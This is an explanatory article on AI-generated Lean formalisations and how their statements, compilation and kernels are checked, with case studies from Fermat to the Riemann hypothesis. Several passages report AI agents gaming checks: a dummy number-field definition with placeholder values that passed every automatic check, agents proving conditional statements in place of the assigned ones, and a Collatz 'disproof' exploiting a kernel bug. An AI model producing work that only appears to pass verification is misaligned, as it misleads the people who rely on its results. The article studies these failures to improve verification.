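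Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two recent papers about Erdős problems. In three runs, it formalised all seven target theorems and the lemmas they needed, 258 results in total. The runs cost \$257, \$189 and \$624 at GPT-5.5's prices. Harmonic's Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

The formal proofs expanded most where the papers gave the least detail. One theorem has a 62-line prose proof with no intermediate lemmas, which took about 84 entries in the blueprint. The step the paper calls "a routine calculation" became 14 lemmas, and the step introduced by "an induction gives" became 22 entries that construct a probability space.

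The system also found a real gap in one of the papers, which uses the inequality $a_n \geq e^n$ throughout a stretch of a sequence $a_n$. The assumptions don't guarantee the inequality for one index in the stretch, and the case under discussion explicitly allows it to fail there. A worker reported the unjustified step, and the repair agent fixed the proof by weakening an earlier lemma.

An earlier version of LeanMarathon worked on the same paper for twelve days and proved none of its four target theorems. Its repair agent wasn't given the paper, so it added lemmas that weren't in the paper and drifted further from it with each round. Its workers were allowed to give up on a lemma on the grounds that its proof would be too long, and they often did. Zhang and colleagues changed both rules at once, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

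### Why a wrong statement can pass

The kernel rejects a proof with a wrong step, but it cannot check whether a statement or definition matches what the mathematician meant, because that meaning is not in the file.

One of LeanMarathon's targets was an upper bound for an infinite sum. Every function in Lean has to return a value, and Mathlib's infinite sum returns 0 for a series of real numbers that doesn't converge, so $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ equals 0 in Lean. The bound therefore held even for divergent series, where it is meaningless. A mathematician who reads such a bound in a paper assumes that the series converges. The repair agent had to add this assumption to the Lean statement.

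Another lemma was about a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one number to another. A chain that never moves satisfied the Lean version, so the lemma imposed no real condition.

The system made a more serious error on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. That proof relies on deep algebraic number theory, almost none of which is in Mathlib, and LeanMarathon forbids assuming missing results as axioms. So the system defined a number field, the central object of the argument, as a dummy record and filled the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed every automatic check. The problem appeared only when the later, geometric part of the proof needed properties that actual number fields have and the dummy lacked. The run then stalled and never reached the theorem.

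### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on his Xena blog, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in the checker?

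His example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem. The following lines adapt his code:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement is false, although it compiles and looks right. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ and $a = 0$, $b = c = 1$ are both counterexamples when $n = 3$. Adding the assumptions `0 < a` and `0 < b` fixes the statement, and $c$ must then also be positive.

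A mistake like this is fairly easy to catch, because nobody will be able to prove the statement and a prover that tries to disprove it will succeed at once. An error that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the assumptions but types `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem now covers no cases and has a one-line proof, which Lean would correctly accept.

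*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the open collection from which DeepMind took its Erdős problems, which has since grown to 7,559 Lean statements. An audit of 100 of them found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the intended problem. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Only the last kind, about 3% of the sample, could let a system claim a result it hadn't proved. People had already reviewed these statements, so unreviewed translations are probably worse.

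Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements in the collection. Over 80% of the errors were made in translating an accurate and explicit source. In other cases the source left something out or was itself wrong. Erdős problem 978 asks whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the $(k-2)$th power of any prime. Attempts to formalise the problem showed that it needed more assumptions, which the website that lists it now includes. Without them, the answer is trivially no if, for example, there is a prime $p$ such that $p^{k-2}$ divides $f(n)$ for every $n$.

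The collection's maintainers rely on three safeguards. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution. New definitions should come with small test theorems. For a definition of "prime", for example, one might prove that 7 is prime and 1 is not. The collection now has 2,144 of these tests. AlphaProof and other provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when one succeeds, the usual reason is a mistake in the statement.

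Reading the statement is harder when Mathlib lacks the concepts it uses. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define, is an extreme case. A proposed Lean version of the statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code, because someone first had to define the objects in it. The conjecture hasn't been proved yet, so we can't use a proof to help test whether those definitions behave as they should.

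The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, including its proof. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He argues that the best evidence that they are correct is that Lean accepted the proof.

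This is good evidence against one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the true one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were loose enough to admit groups that don't belong, the list would be too long and the theorem easier to prove. Only reading the definitions, or proving further theorems about them, would reveal that error.

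### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling a proof is simple in principle, but a large one can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

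Code that compiles may still prove something other than what a reader expects. Sometimes the difference isn't hidden. By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 formalised results in OpenAI's October release doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A file can also be misleading. Rute (2025) pointed out in the Lean community's chat that someone could do this just by declaring contradictory variables somewhere above the theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. He also warned that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. At the time he considered such tricks rare.

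Comparator, the tool that checks submissions to FrontierMath Erdős, settles the third question mechanically. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user still has to trust that the kernel and the sandbox are correct. The user must also not have compiled the untrusted files beforehand, because compiling them could have altered the trusted statement. Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses what its author meant, so people still have to answer the first question.

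### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

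*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the error to nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if one of the ways to build its objects uses another type that is itself built from the type being defined, as when a tree's branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates such a definition into simpler ones. If a parameter of the type played no role in building its objects, it disappeared in the translation, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, and so to a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.

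Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the user's text would have caught the invalid expression. The disproof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but the version used had an unrelated bug and accepted that particular expression anyway. Its developer had fixed the bug a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean4Lean, the reimplementation mentioned at the start, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the original. A second checker gives less protection if it copies the first.

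Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, objects in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel contains too much. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, inductive types are constructed outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. He also considered stored proofs burdensome and unreliable when needed, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through.

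His first point stands, and Lean's developers have since begun simplifying the kernel. His second was out of date within days. An OpenAI researcher used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in the kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught every one. But the researcher was looking for bugs, and no one had encountered these in a real proof.

Errors can also come from the software around the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a screenshot of Lean marking a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, which mishandled extremely large positions, and not in the kernel's logic. It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

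### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new command that exports a finished proof as plain data and runs the kernel on it in a sandbox, separate from the rest of Lean. In its strictest mode, it also runs four other checkers.

One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Every type can be interpreted as a set, and every object as a member of its type, so that everything proved is true of these sets. Con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`, because no set can represent one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker as well as flaws in Lean's logic. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

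The two remaining assumptions are that the set theory is consistent and that Lean's compiler translates con-leche's code correctly. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no one can prove the first without assuming something at least as strong. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler, and the two compilers are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which is mildly circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if that proof depended on it.

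In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he first tried to make a checker justify each step in set theory as it ran. This was too slow, and proving the whole program correct once avoids the repeated work. He says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He counts 36 checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, including some written in Haskell, C# and assembly code.

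### The four questions applied to the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Experts had no readable account to referee, so confidence in the result had to come from the checks. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct, going through Buzzard's questions in order.

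| Question | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files | No errors; dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The theorem against a separate file that imports only Mathlib, with two different tools | Exact match |
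| Is the proof valid? | The exported proof, with the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers | Accepted |

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read. The hypothesis is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$ for a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor of the form $-2(n+1)$ for a natural number $n$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac12$. The excluded numbers $-2, -4, -6, \dots$ are the "trivial" zeros. The formula uses $n + 1$ because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same convention that caused the error in the Fermat statement. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean's version still has to return a value. A reader still has to trust Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$, but many other theorems in the library depend on it.

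In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published the individual results as they came in. He confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had tampered with the definitions. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two proof checkers accepted the exported proof: nanoda after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64.

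Lean4Lean hit its default step limit on five of the files but accepted them after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't yet support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported such definitions, and by the next day the communities' statement also listed con-ron among the checkers that had processed the proof.

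Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Ilunga's fake Fermat proof exploited, so a successful compilation would have been weak evidence by itself that the proof was valid. The separate checkers provide stronger evidence because they worked from the exported data, which contains no code that could run.

Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and also found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines with identical statements. All six kernels that Lean now offers accepted it the next day.

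These checks would have caught a faulty computer, a doctored library, a changed statement or a bug in any one checker. They don't establish that set theory is consistent or that Mathlib's definition matches the intended concept, though mathematicians had been relying on the consistency of set theory long before this proof. I can't think of a published proof of comparable length that anyone has checked as thoroughly.

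### The prose proof remains unchecked

None of this helps much with understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright. The reader has to rely on the Lean code for their proofs.

When a paper includes both a prose proof and a Lean proof, the Lean proof can be valid even if the prose is wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \geq -1$. The faulty proof factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the product is $-1$ but $p(0) = 1$. When asked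 to translate the argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. A user who checked only that Lean accepted the proof would have concluded that the original argument was correct.

Lean theorems can also differ from the results in the research papers they formalise. OpenAI's paper of September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with a Lean formalisation. One of its lemmas concerns the solution $\varphi$ of an equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is a certain derivative. The paper bounds $\varphi$ and its first $m$ derivatives by the first $m + 4$ derivatives of $F$. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it uses the first $m + 5$, and its proof uses a different series. A bound on the fluid's pressure also has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

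Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the prose is wrong, and the mismatches don't affect the main theorem, which Lean checked. But the mismatches matter to readers who want to use the paper's lemmas or learn from its argument, and those readers need ordinary peer review as much as ever.

A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is harder in general than the halting problem. Like Church and Turing's theorem, this result concerns the general case, so we can't infer from it how often a good translator goes wrong on actual papers. Their examples are better evidence of the practical problem. LeanMarathon reduces that problem somewhat by storing a prose proof with every lemma and checking that the prose and Lean proofs cite the same earlier lemmas, but two quite different arguments can cite the same lemmas.

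### Should AI formalise all of mathematics now?

In September 2026 the mathematician Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code". According to Hales, Lichtman asks us to imagine the next trillion lines of code, while Mathlib has 2.5 million. There is a good case for a much larger library. If Mathlib had contained the number theory behind the distance problem, for example, LeanMarathon could have cited it.

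Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, share the goal but object to the hurry. The seven, all experienced in formalisation, argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so another proof of it has value only if people can build on it. They expect the 13 million lines to be of little use. They describe a project on sphere packing in eight dimensions, for which the company Math, Inc. produced a complete AI-generated formalisation in February 2026. The original team tried to clean up the code but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. In their view, a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none, because it wastes money and may discourage people from doing the work properly.

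The two sides disagree mainly about whether quality can be added later. The sphere-packing case suggests that it can't, but models have improved since that case early in the year. The Riemann hypothesis proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, and the checkers guaranteed that the short version proves the same theorems. But a usable library also needs definitions general enough for purposes its authors didn't foresee, and no checker tests for that.

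Independent checkers also can't yet handle very large developments, because they have to process the whole export each time. De Moura reports that one recent project has more than 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. Lean's developers are working on more compact formats and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

I think the case for curating definitions is much stronger than the case for curating proofs. Anyone can replace an ugly proof later without affecting the theorems that cite it. Changing a definition can alter or break everything built on it, and nobody knows what those theorems mean until someone reads the definition. Definitions are also a small part of the total. For the classification of finite simple groups, they make up about 5,600 of the 250,000 lines behind the statement, which a few specialists could read.

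## Theorems formalised or newly proved with AI in 2025 and 2026

Some of the Lean proofs that AI systems wrote in 2025 and 2026 formalise theorems that mathematicians had proved long before, while others establish new results. People contributed to all of them, with contributions ranging from one-line instructions to a central idea.

### Translating known proofs

| Theorem | Proved in | Formalised by | Working time | Lines of Lean |
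|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem, with an error bound | 1896–99 | Math, Inc., 2025 | 3 weeks | About 25,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 2016 | Math, Inc., 2026 | 2 weeks | About 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | Anthropic, August 2026 | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983, with a gap closed in 2004 | Axiom, October 2026 | 24 days | 43 million |

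The prime number theorem estimates $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$. Near a large number $t$, about one number in $\ln t$ is prime, which suggests the estimate

$$\mathrm{Li}(x) = \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}.$$

The prime number theorem states that the ratio of $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$, to the logarithmic integral $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ tends to 1 as $x$ grows. Jeremy Avigad's group formalised one proof in Isabelle in 2004 and John Harrison formalised another in HOL Light in 2009, long before language models could help. In January 2024 the mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich set the challenge of proving a stronger version in Lean, with a bound on the error. Volunteers had made partial progress after 18 months, and Math, Inc.'s agent Gauss completed the proof in September 2025, working from a prose plan that people had written and kept revising.

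Gauss next formalised two proofs about sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than one called $E_8$, which fills $\pi^4/384$ of the space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had already shown that any function satisfying certain sign conditions gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska found a function whose limit is exactly the density of $E_8$, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues found one for 24 dimensions. For the eight-dimensional case, Gauss could build on definitions and a plan from the human team that later discarded its code. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof.

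### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, suppose that $a^p + b^p = c^p$ for some prime $p \geq 5$ and consider the curve

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

Ken Ribet proved that such a curve cannot be modular, which roughly means that no function from a family of very symmetric functions encodes its numbers of solutions. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved that every curve of this kind is modular. So the curve cannot exist, and therefore neither can the solution.

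The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard, who has been formalising a more modern proof, points out in his Xena post *FLT* (2026) that this proof works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes were already covered, because Lean had a proof for regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalisation tools, ran the project. According to Anthropic, his mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". In early attempts, the agents soon lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform Peng designed with colleagues at Columbia. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements that shows each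 agent what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and attaches a prose description to every statement so that agents can find and reuse it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline from 7 to 17 August. During that period, dozens of agents wrote about six billion tokens, and the finished proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

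Buzzard says we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the formalisation. He was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and as far as he can see the formalisation adds nothing to the early literature. He is excited because if agents can translate thousands of pages in eleven days, they can also check parts of number theory he is less sure of, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts". His own project, which has £1 million over five years, also promised additions to Mathlib and a document for exploring the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document.

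Smaller projects no longer need a company's budget. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal AI subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### A gap in the classification of finite simple groups

Buzzard's hope that machines would find errors in the literature came true within two months. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports many misprints in these articles and 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to deviate from them.

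Axiom's staff began on 1 October with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed one by one. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that an agent asked to prove a statement $B$ would instead prove "if $A$, then $B$", where nobody had proved $A$. Lean accepted these proofs, since they were valid, and Axiom later had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. On 13 October dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone task. The team then split the remaining work into smaller pieces and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine.

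The agents also started from an existing project, Qiuzhen-CFSG, which contributed about 1.2 million lines. By August a team around Tsinghua University's Qiuzhen College had formalised four theorems on the way to the classification, in 994,000 lines, as 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

The most serious error was in a 1986 paper by John Walter on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definition. For a finite group $G$, let $O(G)$ be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element $t$, other than the identity, with $t^2 = 1$, and its centraliser $C_G(t)$ consists of the elements that commute with it. The group is unbalanced if, for some involution $t$,

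$$O(C_G(t)) \not\subseteq O(G).$$

The group of even permutations of seven objects is unbalanced. Let $t$ swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The two 3-cycles on 5, 6 and 7 commute with $t$, and together with the identity they form a three-element normal subgroup of the centraliser of $t$. But the whole group is simple, so its $O(G)$ contains only the identity. The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups.

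Walter's argument assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads to simple groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample in the group of $2 \times 2$ matrices with determinant 1 whose entries come from the number system with 49 elements, counting $M$ and $-M$ as the same. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of this group, and doing it twice changes nothing because $x^{49} = x$. The elements this symmetry fixes form a group whose simple part is the corresponding matrix group over the number system with seven elements. That simple group has 168 members and does not belong to Walter's family.

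The theorem is true, but its published proof had a false step. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested a way to avoid that step. The agents then proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", about when certain subgroups keep their simple part, and combined it with known theorems to complete the proof. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that does not need the new result.

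Another of the 34 cases concerns a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's long work of 2004, which had closed the last known gap in the classification. The lemma states that two quantities are equal, but in one small group the first is 1 where the lemma requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality repairs the lemma, but a later step needed the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the remaining cases.

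### The Jacobian conjecture

A new theorem doesn't always need a long proof. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x,\; y + x^2).$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map of the plane measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x, y + x^2)$, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, $(x, y) \mapsto (x, y - x^2)$. The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

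In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes it as a map of degree 7 in three complex variables that is not injective. Because it sends two different points to the same point, it has no inverse. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

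Checking the counterexample takes only algebra. One computes the determinant, sees that it is constant, and substitutes two points into the formulas. Someone verified it in Isabelle within a day, though a computer algebra system could have done so in moments. Finding the map was the hard part, and formalisation adds little to the certainty of the result. Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional case of the conjecture, which is still open.

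### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity $u$ of an incompressible fluid changes:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\, \Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the Euler equations. The famous question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time.

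This is easier with a force. One can choose a flow that blows up and define $f$ to make the equation hold, but $f$ then normally becomes infinitely rough as well. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for years on constructions that limit this roughness. Tao (2026) explains that their approach repeatedly adds small, localised, high-frequency waves to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each new wave exponentially, until the wave dominates just before the blowup and can amplify the next one. They could make the force fairly regular, though not smooth.

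Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used several language models to complete this programme with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related equations. Buckmaster says they had the Euler result on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later. He also says the first AI-written proof he saw was the worst he had ever read. They then worked around the clock to understand it.

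They published on 7 September, earlier than they had planned. Hours later OpenAI announced a proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, with a manuscript and about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Charles Fefferman's official description of the Millennium problem accepts blowup with a smooth force as an answer, so OpenAI answered the question as posed. Mathematicians cared most about the version without a force, however, and Liu denies that OpenAI's version is the Millennium problem because the one without a force is harder and more interesting.

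Liu also mentions a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Bastounis and colleagues documented mismatches in the lemmas and arguments, but not in the blowup theorem itself.

### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea behind his own results, and he suspected from the start that OpenAI's proof also used it. He knew of almost nobody else who was approaching the problem through a smooth force, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that approach within a few days. He says OpenAI staff first told him that the model had received little human input. They later described a whole team that had started with the problem without a force and tried easier problems first. By his account, all of this happened after word of his and Alpöge's progress had reached the company.

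He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his sessions with its coding tool, which contained all of the pair's drafts, and says he got no answer. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether the company had used his data. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work. According to Live Science, it also says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

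No public evidence settles the matter. The Lean file shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it doesn't record how anyone found the argument. In the past, mathematicians had to explain a proof to get it accepted, and they usually said where the ideas came from. Liu reports similar suspicions about some of the ten results that OpenAI released in August.

### Navier–Stokes without a force

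On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with $f = 0$. They worked with a flow that is nearly self-similar: after a certain time it looks the same as before, only smaller and faster. If $u(x, t)$ solves the equations without a force, so does $2u(2x, 4t)$, which is half the size, twice as fast and over in a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow keeps turning into such a copy of itself. If the first stage lasts one second, all the stages together last

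$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$$

seconds, while the speed doubles without end.

A computer first finds an approximate solution, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this one of the expected routes. The Lean library has about 600,000 lines. According to Liu, the pair had not yet released the numerical part. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the unforced Euler equations.

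### What the Riemann hypothesis says

On the same day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how irregular the primes can be. For $s > 1$ the zeta function is a sum over all whole numbers, and Euler showed that it is also a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac1{2^s} + \frac1{3^s} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-s}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 3^{-s}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 5^{-s}} \cdots$$

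Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) explains why multiplying together one factor for each prime produces every whole number exactly once. The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Each whole number comes from only one combination of these because it is a product of primes in only one way.

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found an exact formula for the number of primes. Each non-trivial zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to this formula, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster its wave grows. The hypothesis is that all these zeros have real part $\tfrac12$, which keeps every wave down to roughly the size of $\sqrt{x}$. It is equivalent to the existence of a constant $C$ with

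$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \leq C \sqrt{x}\, \ln x \quad \text{for all } x \geq 2.$$

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ differs from this count by only about 130. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the error stays comparably small for all larger $x$. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the best possible control over the count. The generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved, gives the same control over primes in an arithmetic progression, such as those that end in 7.

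### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Claude had already been asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. It failed, but Anthropic reported that it proved a new partial result about the zeros, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined. The successful attempt was quicker. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis.

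Sergei Stepanov had found an elementary proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which one counts points on a curve over a finite number system. The trick is to construct a polynomial that vanishes at every point one wants to count, and vanishes $m$ times over at each. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with repetition, so if there are $N$ points, then

$$N m \leq D, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N \leq \frac{D}{m}.$$

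With $D = 1000$ and $m = 10$, there are at most 100 points. The argument uses derivatives to check whether a polynomial vanishes repeatedly. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument had not previously worked for the ordinary primes.

Alpöge writes that he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new and surprising, and steered the work to the right analogue for the primes. Fourier analysis in the simplified setting suggested using theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would imitate one repetition of a zero. For a sum over prime powers up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude "far outpaced" him from then on.

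The strategy therefore seems to have come from mathematical conversation and to have been formalised afterwards. Lean may also have helped, though how much is unclear. Anthropic reported in its account of the Fermat project that Claude often formalises a new result while still looking for the proof, and appears to use the finished pieces to test its guesses. Torres (2026) relates in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta's reporter Konstantin Kakaes stresses the months of repeated guidance from an expert, which OpenAI's single-prompt results of October lacked.

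### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. Alpöge added that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway, so he had let the Lean version grow, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

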